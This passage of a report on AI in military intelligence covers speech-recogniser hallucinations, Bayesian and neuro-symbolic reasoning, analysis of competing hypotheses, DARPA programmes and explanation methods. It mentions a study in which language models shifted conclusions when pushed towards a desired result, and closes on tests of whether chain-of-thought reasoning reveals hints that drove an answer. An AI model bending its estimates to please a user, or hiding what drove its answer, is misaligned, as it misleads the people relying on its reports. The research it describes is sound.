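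A radar can still measure how the boat moves. Reifschneider simulated attacks in which boats that the camera had labelled as pleasure craft headed straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots. A check on how fast they were approaching caught 94–95% of them, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone. Using both checks raised false alarms for 12.3% of real pleasure craft. If 200 of these approached in a day, about 25 would set off an alarm, and on most days none of them would be an attacker. The study was entirely digital and used ships' own position reports in place of radar.

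### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write words that were not spoken in the recording. Zolkepli ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of the clips of quiet room noise, 89.9% of those with other sounds, and 97% of those with music. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set of non-speech clips, which fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity. A 2025 study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found a rate of 40.3%. The rates vary because researchers use different sounds and count different things as invented text.

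Newer recognisers do better but still produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of noise-only files. The invented text can be specific. One of the older models in *HalluAudio* (2026) was given white noise and asked what the speaker said, and it answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie."

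Speech recognition systems invent text much less often when a recording contains speech, as intercepted calls usually do. A 2024 study of more than 13,000 recordings, many from people with a language disorder, found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer.

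Recording quality strongly affects how often speech recognition systems invent text. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clear signs of invented text, such as words where a separate detector found no voice. These signs appeared in 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech, 2.9% of clips of meetings recorded by distant microphones, and 54.7% of clips from noisy online videos. Recordings from a hidden microphone or a radio left open between messages are more like the meetings and videos than the read speech, so an agency that tests on clean recordings will greatly underestimate how often its system invents text.

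In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven speech recognisers on company earnings calls and had people label 3,611 of the hardest clips. The recognisers invented text in 21–44% of these clips. The researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed, so this range does not represent everyday use. All seven systems had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "okay" and "thank you", and six invented "yes". In a transcript of two officers discussing an order, an invented "yes" or "okay" would look like consent. Because the systems tend to invent the same things, a second recogniser that produces the same word gives weaker confirmation than it seems to.

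Suppressing invented words can also remove real speech. One version of Whisper, which its developers had trained to output nothing when nobody speaks, wrote words for 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of non-speech sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone actually said, compared with 69.8% for ordinary large-v3. Zolkepli reduced this tradeoff by also training Whisper on recordings of people saying the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of real phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

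### Languages and dialects

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It treats every word as equally important. A transcript that drops the "no" from "no civilians in the building" has an error rate of only 5% if that is the only mistake in a 20-word message.

Whisper large-v3 has a word error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks and 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which people often switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence. Part of this gap comes from comparing careful reading with ordinary talk. Zolkepli tested Whisper more broadly, on 20 recordings in each of 58 languages. It got 7.5% of characters wrong in the typical language, but the average was 30.5% because it did far worse in some languages. The error rate was 15% or higher in 23 languages. An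 analyst who knows the system mainly from English transcripts will therefore trust it too much in many other languages.

Dialects cause similar trouble after transcription. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns against using software built to detect sentiment in one dialect of Arabic to judge social movements across the Middle East. Training a recogniser for the local language may help, but it can also make the recogniser less accurate in ways that an English test will not reveal. One version of Whisper adapted for Malay had an error rate of 3.5% on English audiobooks, down from 4.5% for the version it was built on. In the typical language of the 58, however, it made more errors than there were characters to transcribe, and on the real Malaysian speech its error rate was 42.3%, up from 35.4%.

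## Turning detections and transcripts into reasoning that can be checked

An analyst or a program usually has to combine a flagged building or a line of translated speech with other evidence to reach a conclusion, and reasons can get lost at this step too. One way to keep them is to use a neuro-symbolic system, in which neural networks only recognise things and a separate layer of explicit rules or probabilities draws conclusions from what they recognise. The networks are still opaque, but people can read every step after recognition and reject one without rejecting the rest.

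### From outputs to statements

The software first has to turn each output into a statement with a probability, a source and a date. "Launcher, 0.91" might become "Vehicle 3 at the northern depot is a missile launcher; probability 0.80; satellite image of 2 March; detector version 4.2". The probability is lower than the score because, in the earlier calibration example, the detector was right only 80% of the time when it scored above 0.9.

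Text needs more preparation, because a passage may contain several claims or none. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a language model extracts the claim each passage makes about a question, standardizes names and dates, and scores how strongly the passage supports each rival answer. A passage that doesn't address the question gets scores near zero, which the system counts as ignorance rather than evidence against any answer. Intelligence work needs the same distinction, because a report may not mention civilians even when they are present.

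Rules can then act on the statements. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a system that chooses landing sites for drones. Neural networks recognise people and obstacles, and written rules reject any site too close to them. In a test scene at a skateboard park, the researchers switched the system from ordinary landings to emergency and rescue missions by changing how it ranked the remaining sites, while keeping the image recognition and safety rules the same. Someone who thinks the minimum distance from people is too short can increase it without retraining a network.

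### One building and three pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine uncertain evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

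In the invented city where one building in 1,000 is military, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a military building as a civilian one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 95 to 999, which is the 8.7% probability calculated earlier.

Next, the agency intercepts a call in which an officer refers to the building as a headquarters. Suppose it would intercept such a call for 40% of military buildings and 2% of civilian ones, since officers sometimes lie and linguists sometimes match a call to the wrong address. The call is then 20 times as likely if the building is military, which raises the chance that it is military to about 66%. Finally, a database lists the building as a headquarters. If the database lists 60% of military buildings and 6% of civilian ones this way, the listing is 10 times as likely for a military building, and the chance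 rises to about 95%.

| Evidence | Source and date | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building in 1,000 is military | City survey, January | – | 0.1% |
| Detector flags the building | Satellite image, 2 March | 95 | 8.7% |
| Officer calls it a headquarters | Intercepted call, 3 March, report 114 | 20 | 66% |
| Database lists it as a headquarters | Entry of 4 March, citing report 114 | 10 | 95% |

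The multiplication is correct, but the last row is wrong. The database entry cites report 114, the report of the call. Somebody would have made that entry whether or not the officer was telling the truth, so it adds no information. Its ratio should be 1, which leaves the figure at 66%.

An entry from an independent source might instead be out of date, like the one for the school in Minab. If the entry is nine years old and gives no evidence of how people use the building today, its ratio is also 1. An old entry may still have some value, because many buildings keep the same use, and a ratio of 2 would give 79%. A reviewer can find either fault by reading the source and date column. A summary stating that imagery, an intercept and a database all identify the building as a headquarters would list the same three items but hide both problems.

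The reviewer can also test how much the figure depends on each item. Suppose a second linguist decides that the officer meant a different street. If the database entry is independent and current, removing the call leaves the figure at 49%. If the entry came from the call, the reviewer must remove it too, and the figure falls back to 8.7%.

The table both justifies and accurately explains the steps after the detector's label, because the software multiplied exactly these numbers. It does not explain why the detector flagged the building.

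### Probabilistic logic and Bayesian networks

Real cases have rules and exceptions as well as a list of evidence. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepProbLog, a programming language for such cases. It descends from Prolog, a 1972 language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. ProbLog added a probability to each fact, and DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply that probability after processing an image or a sound.

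The software calculates with possible worlds, as *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains. Each world is one combination of true and false facts. Its probability is the product of *p* for each true fact and 1 − *p* for each false one, where *p* is the probability that the fact is true. The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which the rules make it true.

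An analyst might have three facts about a depot, each with a probability: a vehicle is a launcher (0.9), its crew is present (0.7), and an officer has ordered a launch (0.5). A rule states that the site is preparing to fire if it has a launcher with a crew, or if an officer has ordered a launch. There are eight possible worlds. The four that include an order have a total probability of 0.5. The world with a launcher and a crew but no order has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. The rule's conditions aren't met in the other three, so the probability that the site is preparing to fire is 0.5 + 0.315 = 0.815. If a linguist finds that the "order" was a mistranslation, the analyst sets the probability of that fact to zero and the result drops to 0.63.

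*Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) applies a related language to drone missions and adds continuous quantities such as distance.

The multiplication in the depot example assumes that the three facts are independent. A Bayesian network lets people show which facts depend on others. It is a diagram in which each claim has a point and a table of probabilities, and an arrow connects two claims when one directly influences the other. For the building, an analyst would draw an arrow from the call to the database entry. Once the software has taken the call into account, the entry no longer changes the result.

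Every practical model leaves out most of the possible arrows between statements, because including them all would take too many numbers. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) gives an example with 600 true-or-false statements. If any of them may depend on any others, the model needs 2^600 numbers, which is more than 10^180. If they fall into 60 separate groups of ten, it needs 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. Each missing arrow is an assumption of independence, so a reviewer has to look for missing arrows as well as check the ones that are there.

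### Concept bottlenecks and argument graphs

A concept bottleneck model makes a single classifier easier to check. The network first predicts features that people have named, such as a long tube, eight wheels or a filling hatch. A simpler model then chooses a label, such as "launcher", from these features alone. An analyst who sees a hatch that the network missed can correct that entry, and the label may change to "water tanker". Grosof lists concept bottlenecks among the possible ways to join machine learning to logic. However, somebody has to mark every feature on the training images. If the network passes on detailed scores instead of yes-or-no answers, those scores may also carry other information about the image, a problem called leakage. The final label can then depend on something that none of the feature names describe.

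Much intelligence is hard to put into numbers at all. Argument graphs record how the evidence supports a conclusion without requiring a probability for each step. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built one that people and a language model edit together. It uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that divides an argument into six parts. For the building, they might be:

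- *Claim*: the building is a headquarters.
- *Grounds*: an officer called it one on 3 March.
- *Warrant*, the assumption that makes the grounds relevant: officers on this radio network use real addresses.
- *Backing* for the warrant: earlier calls on the network named sites that drones later confirmed.
- *Qualifier*: as of 3 March.
- *Rebuttal*: the officer may have known that others were listening.

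Analysts often leave the warrant unstated. The draft about the northern depot relied on the assumption that the fuel was for missiles, and a graph with an empty space for the warrant would have prompted someone to write that assumption down.

In GroundWork, the language model can only propose changes to the argument, and a person must accept each one before it is added. The parts that software extracted from the source documents stay unchanged, so if a user rejects one as a misreading, an investigator can still see the original extraction.

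Four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system. None worked in intelligence, and the study did not measure whether their conclusions were right. The experts distinguished the role of a piece of evidence from its standing, which depended on its authority, credibility, age and context. This revealed a weakness of the scheme, because a line from a database entry to a claim looks the same whether the entry is one day or nine years old, unless the graph also shows the date.

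### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies had a method for setting out their reasoning long before these systems. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates every combination from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count, so the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. A guide to the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial questions where analysts want to "leave an audit trail".

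Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) criticise ACH's scoring in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. If one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, ACH ranks the second higher, although almost nothing supports it. ACH also doesn't account for base rates. In the invented city, the detector's flag is consistent with a military building and highly inconsistent with a civilian one, so after the flag alone ACH would rank "military" first, even though the probability that the building is military is 8.7%.

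The researchers also tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in the method and had to use it. Each analyst estimated the chance that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The task gave the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact fitted. The researchers compared the analysts' estimates with the probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule.

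The ACH group's estimates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the control group's by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, and the results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by two points to increasing it by 11. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. ACH users were much better at rating which facts were useful, but this did not make their estimates more accurate.

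Simple corrections afterwards helped more. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and then averaging all 50 adjusted sets cut it to 9. Part of this gain is mechanical, since averaging random numbers also reduces the error. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

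The test is weaker evidence about ACH in daily use. The analysts averaged 14 months in the job. About 80% of the control group drew up a similar table without being told to, so the experiment tested ACH's scoring more than the habit of writing evidence down. The benchmark also treated the 12 facts as independent. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate, which real sources seldom provide. Still, agencies have taught ACH for years in the belief that it improves judgement, and the best evidence here does not support that belief. The audit trail is a separate benefit, because a reviewer can use the table of ratings to find a mistake even if the table did not help the analyst avoid it.

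Researchers now give the same techniques to language models. *Before the Action* (2026) evaluated 15 models on 988 cases and let them choose from 12 techniques, including ACH. Its main score comes from another language model, which compares the answers and judges their hypotheses. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model gives accurate probabilities.

### What DARPA's programmes built

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded several attempts to automate this kind of reasoning. Its AIDA programme tried to preserve competing interpretations. According to DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives*, analysts often study text, images and other media separately, and in each study they drop alternatives for lack of evidence even when nothing contradicts them. When someone combines the results late in the process, the results seem to agree, although nobody has compared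 the alternatives.

NIST, the US standards agency, ran the tests, and its *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022) describes how the systems worked. They extracted people, places, events and the relations between them from each document and stored them as a graph. They then merged the graphs from all the documents and produced a ranked list of claims about a topic, including conflicting ones. Every item in a graph had to be justified by an exact stretch of text or a box on an image, so an analyst could trace a claim back to the words or pixels behind it.

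NIST tested the systems in 2019, 2020 and 2022. In the last round, the systems processed documents about COVID-19 in English, Spanish and Russian. Assessors compared the ranked claims with a reference list, and a detail counted as correct only if the cited document supported it. *GAIA at SM-KBP 2019* reports that a team led by the University of Southern California performed best in extraction. Freedman, Chang and colleagues (2023) write in *GAIA* that the team delivered its claim-detection software to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The NIST tests scored the software's output but did not measure whether analysts who used it reached better judgements.

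IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set a narrower aim for its REASON programme. The software suggests evidence that an analyst has not considered and helps to show which explanation has the strongest support, but IARPA (2022) specifies that the software should not do the analysis or write the report. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* cites the Curveball fabrications as a reason for the programme.

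DARPA's ANSR programme applied neuro-symbolic methods to machines that act. *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* announced its teams in September 2023. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes one team's system, which searches for particular cars from a simulated drone. A mission might be to find a red SUV in a 500-metre square of suburb within five minutes. A language model writes short programs that call on networks to find cars and classify their colour and type. The detections then enter an explicit model of the neighbourhood, which discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall, and uses Bayes' rule to combine repeated sightings of the same car. The system reports a car once the probability of a match passes a threshold, and a planner uses the same model to decide where to fly next.

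The full system found 61.8% of the cars. Without the explicit model it found 40.3%, and a baseline combining an existing detector and route planner found 29.6%. With the older route planner, adding the explicit model made the system's reports more accurate but raised the success rate only from 36.2% to 36.3%. Apparently the model helped most when the planner could act on it.

The test was also easier than a real mission because the system started with a perfect map of the walls, trees and roads. It could therefore reject any report of a car inside a wall with complete confidence. With an old map, the same rule could reject a real car parked where a building used to stand. Even in the simulation, only 68.7% of the full system's reports of cars during flight were correct.

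A newer programme, CLARA, aims to build logic into machine learning itself. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the usual industry approach of "tack[ing]" reasoning software onto a language model. In CLARA, every conclusion should come with an automatic proof. Grosof, the programme manager, requires proofs that a user can open one level of detail at a time, and the systems must make no more errors than the best existing methods. An amendment to the call for proposals gives 22 June 2026 as the expected start (DARPA, 2026).

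One applicant asked DARPA whether such proofs would be enough to show that people can understand the system, or whether teams should plan for ethics approval to test it on people. DARPA answered in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need that approval. Explainability will therefore probably be measured mainly by the form of the proof. A proof in small steps should be easier to read, but only a test with users can show whether they notice a wrong step.

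### Right answers from wrong concepts

Developers can train the networks and the rules of a neuro-symbolic system together, using only the final answers. In a standard exercise, the system receives pictures of two handwritten digits and their sum, such as 5, but not the label for each digit. The software adjusts the network towards readings that give the right sum. This saves the work of labelling each digit, but it can teach the network the wrong labels.

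*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that always mistakes each for the other will still stop at the right moments. Nothing in the training favours the correct labels, because swapped labels lead to the same actions. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) argues that reasoning shortcuts often come from a symmetry in the rules. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and every training pair adds up to 3. A network that reads 0 as 3, 3 as 0, 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 will satisfy every example, but it will fail on any pair that adds up to 4.

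In a military system, the rule might be to raise an alert for a launcher or an air-defence radar. A network that swapped the two labels would still raise every alert correctly in testing. But the written chain of reasoning would list a launcher at a site that had only a radar, and an analyst might predict a missile attack from that. A reviewer who checked only the logic would miss the error. Someone has to compare the intermediate labels with the images, and testers have to measure the accuracy of both the labels and the final alerts.

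More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) traces it to training sets that contain the final label but not the concepts behind it, and proposes a remedy based on prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. Developers can also label the concepts and train the detectors separately, which removes the main cause but gives up the labour saved by using only final labels.

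### Things the rules have no words for

Rules can use only the concepts that someone has put into the system. In his presentation of CLARA, Grosof gives the example of a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. This rule works only if a detector has "school bus" on its list of labels and recognises the bus. If the detector finds 90% of school buses, the rule won't protect the other 10%, even if the reasoning is rigorously proved.

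Many rule languages make this worse because they treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. When the detector misses the school bus, the software infers that none is nearby and produces a valid proof that the strike is allowed. A safer rule would require positive evidence that no bus is there, such as a recent, unobstructed view of the whole area with every large vehicle identified. That rule would block more attacks, including some lawful ones, so commanders and lawyers should choose between the two rules together with programmers.

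Some subjects suit written rules better than others. Grosof reports a pilot project on an American banking regulation in which rules produced about one-hundredth as many false alarms as the mostly manual method then in use. Banking regulations define many of their terms, but no treaty defines direct participation in hostilities, so whoever turned that phrase into rules would be settling a legal question that states have left open. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), identifies the difficulty of reducing complex subjects to fixed patterns and rules as a main obstacle to practical use.

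### False independence and invented numbers

Counting the same information twice can change the conclusion more than any other mistake in the building example. Suppose staff run a second detector, almost identical to the first, on the same satellite image, and it also flags the building. This second result adds almost no new information. But if staff treat it as independent and give it a ratio of 95, the odds become 1 × 95 × 95 to 999, and the calculated chance that the building is military rises from 8.7% to 90%.

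Different kinds of evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. An army that builds a decoy headquarters may park vehicles outside and send false radio messages about it, so the image and the call would both be wrong. DARPA's *ANSR* notes that machine learning often treats data as independent, although real observations tend to have common causes. A source column shows when a database entry repeats a call, but not when one deception produced both the image and the call. To catch that, someone has to think of the deception and add it to the model as a hypothesis.

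The ratios may rest on little evidence. To justify a ratio of 20 for the intercepted call, an agency would need records of many similar calls and of what the buildings turned out to be. It will seldom have them, so an analyst or a language model has to estimate the ratio. If a fair estimate could be anywhere between 5 and 50, the chance after accounting for the call is between 32% and 83%, and reporting only "66%" would overstate the precision. The table should show the range, who chose the ratio, and on what basis.

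Language models can easily produce such numbers in bulk. In *EvidentialRAG*, a fairly small model supplies the evidence scores that the rest of the system combines. Users would have to compare those scores with known outcomes before treating them as likelihoods. A model's estimates may also depend on what the user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 language models on artificial data with known answers. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often among those most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular result. If a commander's request implies that the building is a headquarters, a model might give the call a ratio of 50 instead of 20, and every later calculation would still be correct. An agency can reduce this risk by fixing the ratio for each type of evidence before anyone asks about a particular building.

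### Models that go straight from image to prose

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text and can write an assessment without a separate reasoning layer. Its assessment of the satellite picture might be that the building is probably a headquarters because it has antennas on the roof and military vehicles in the yard. Because the model has no fixed list of labels, the assessment may also include a playground behind the building that a detector trained on vehicles would ignore. When a target is near civilians, such a detail can matter more than a clear chain of probabilities.

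However, the model's answer is harder to contest. A reviewer can check whether the antennas are there, but the text gives no base rate, so nobody can tell whether "probably" accounts for 999 of every 1,000 buildings being civilian. The reviewer also cannot remove the vehicles from the evidence and recalculate. Asking the model again without them may produce a different answer, but part of the change could come from rewording the question. In the explicit version, changing one ratio changes the result by a known amount and leaves the other inputs the same.

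Cai and colleagues object that large multimodal models are hard to interpret when they fail and have no explicit representation of the world to update. But they compared their system with a detector that accepts typed object names, not a model that writes assessments, so their results do not show which approach is right more often. A strong multimodal model may well beat a set of rules on some tasks. If so, an armed force that insisted on rules would make more errors on those tasks, but it would be able to find them.

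A multimodal model and explicit rules can also work together. The model generates candidate statements, each linked to a box on the image, and the rules combine them. *Neurosymbolic Inference On Foundation Models For Remote Sensing Text-to-image Retrieval* (2025) similarly joins general-purpose models to symbolic reasoning to search satellite images with complex queries. An analyst could then add anything the rules cannot express, such as the playground, as a separate objection.

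Intelligence agencies are now asking for more automation than IARPA planned for REASON. ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* describes COSMIC, a program to combine commercial satellite data with other location data and develop AI agents that use it to answer intelligence questions. An analyst can dispute an answer one observation at a time if the agents store each observation with its date and source. With only the answer, the analyst has to find the evidence again.

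## Explaining what a neural network or language model did

Explicit rules and probabilities make the later steps of an argument easy to inspect, but they start from a label such as "launcher" and do not explain why the detector assigned that label. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining individual outputs of neural networks. These explanations can be convincing but wrong, so the main test is how faithful they are to what the network did.

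People can like an explanation that is inaccurate. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires in such studies mostly cover transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. An analyst could give an explanation the highest rating on all five even if it misdescribes the network.

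### Four ways to explain one label

Consider again the satellite picture in which a model labelled a lorry "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. A heat map colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to that score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used way to compute one for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of coarse grids, one for each feature, and each grid records how strongly that feature appears in each part of the image. The software then takes these steps:

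1. It picks the score to explain, here the one for "launcher".
2. It calculates how much that score would change if each number in each grid rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives a weight for that feature.
4. At each position, it multiplies every feature's value by its weight and adds up the results.
5. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it in.

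Suppose there are three features with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. A square on the lorry with feature values of 4, 1 and 0 gets a total of 2.2 (0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1). A square of bare ground with values of 0, 0 and 5 gets −0.5, which is set to zero. The lorry therefore appears bright and the ground dark.

The map is coarse. In many networks, each square of the last grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or four metres across if a pixel spans 12.5 centimetres. The map can therefore place the evidence on the lorry, but cannot separate the cylinder from a filling hatch on top of it. It also does not show what the network detected in the highlighted area. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps for "launcher" and "water tanker" could likewise both highlight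 the cylinder.

Feature attribution divides the score among parts of the input. One version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the "launcher" score is 0.10 with both the cylinder and the wheels hidden, 0.70 with only the cylinder visible, 0.20 with only the wheels visible, and 0.91 with both visible. Revealing the cylinder adds 0.60 if the wheels are still hidden and 0.71 if they are already visible, so its share is the average, 0.655. The wheels get 0.155 by the same method, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.81. The result depends on how the software hides things. A grey patch over the cylinder is unlike anything in the training images, so the network's response to it may have little to do with the cylinder. An input with 20 parts has over a million combinations of hidden and visible parts, so practical tools estimate the shares from a sample.

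A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different label, for example "with a hatch visible on the cylinder, the label would be 'water tanker'". Anyone with access to the model can check this by editing the picture and running the model again. It also tells a sceptical analyst, who is likely to ask, why the model did not choose "water tanker". But a counterfactual can be true and useless, because many networks also change their label when a few pixels change in ways no person would notice. One picture usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the analyst sees only the ones the software selects.

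Example-based explanations show the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one. If the five nearest images are all launchers at desert bases, the analyst may suspect that the sand influenced the label. If one of them is a mislabelled tanker, a tester has found an error to correct. But similarity inside the network does not prove that those images caused the new image's label, and the method works only if the supplier hands over its training images.

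### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all of them in stages or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing real about the objects, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

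Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a great deal. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed much the same even when every layer was random, so the method failed the test. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps to get sharper pictures, also failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both failed methods "essentially edge detectors". On the satellite picture, they would draw a crisp outline of the lorry even if the network could no longer recognise anything.

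Yet in *Grad-CAM*'s user tests, Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users pick the stronger of two networks that had made identical predictions. Helping users therefore doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network.

Later work qualified this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. For one of them, the correlation between old and new maps fell almost to zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects and networks trained to label only one of them, so the correct location was known. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and so passed the sanity check.

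Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive, and passing it is only a minimum requirement. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary picture. An armed force could build its own version of the two-object test. It would paste lorries with a known mark onto different kinds of ground, train a network so that only the mark determines the label, and see which explanation methods find the mark. This would help it choose a method, but would not verify the map for a particular lorry in the field.

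A faithful map can also look wrong. Shaya's radar network relied heavily on the ground around the vehicles, so a faithful map would often highlight the ground. An analyst who expects it to highlight the vehicle might reject the map as faulty and prefer one from an edge detector.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from about 2017 to 2021, contributed to much of this field's growth. According to Wood, the programme aimed to make models easier to explain while keeping their performance high, and to help people understand, "appropriately trust" and manage them. Trust is appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so an explanation that only makes users more confident does not achieve the second aim.

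The programme considered two kinds of user: analysts deciding which of a system's findings to pass on, and operators deciding when to rely on a drone or robot. Research teams built explanation methods and tested them on people, many recruited online rather than from the armed forces.

The programme's managers reported in 2021 that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that users needed help, and explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and no single type suited everyone. These findings are older than today's language models, and they concern how useful an explanation is to its user more than how accurately it reflects what the model did.

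### Models that are interpretable by design

DARPA's original call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. Rudin disputed this trade-off in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can follow directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Rudin's main argument is that any explanation simpler than an opaque model must sometimes be unfaithful to it, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, the explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin pointed to predictions of reoffending, where a few rules about age and criminal record did about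 as well as a complicated commercial product.

Interpretable rules are harder to write for images and speech, because a single pixel or slice of sound doesn't mean anything to a reader the way age or previous convictions do. Nobody has written a short list of rules about pixels that reliably finds missile launchers. Developers can build networks that are partly interpretable, for instance by using the concept bottlenecks described earlier or by comparing parts of a new image with learned examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another approach, a classifier whose output people can trace to individual patches of the image. The maps of each patch's contribution changed substantially when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, which is some evidence that the maps reflect what the model uses. But a neural network still calculates each contribution, so the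 analyst learns which patches mattered but not why.

If an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, someone has to decide whether its explanations justify the extra errors. Suppose an opaque detector mislabels 50 of every 1,000 vehicles and an interpretable one mislabels 70. The second leaves fewer errors only if its explanations help reviewers catch at least 21 more mistakes than they would with the first. Experiments with reviewers can show whether they do for a given system. The choice may matter less for speech, because a linguist who doubts a word can play the recording.

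### Whether written reasons mention what drove the answer

Language models can generate explanations for their answers in ordinary prose. Many now produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. Separate software produces a heat map after the network has finished, but a chain of thought is part of the process, because the model generates each new word using the ones it has already written. The steps can therefore influence the answer, though they may leave out something that influenced it more.

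To test whether a language model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

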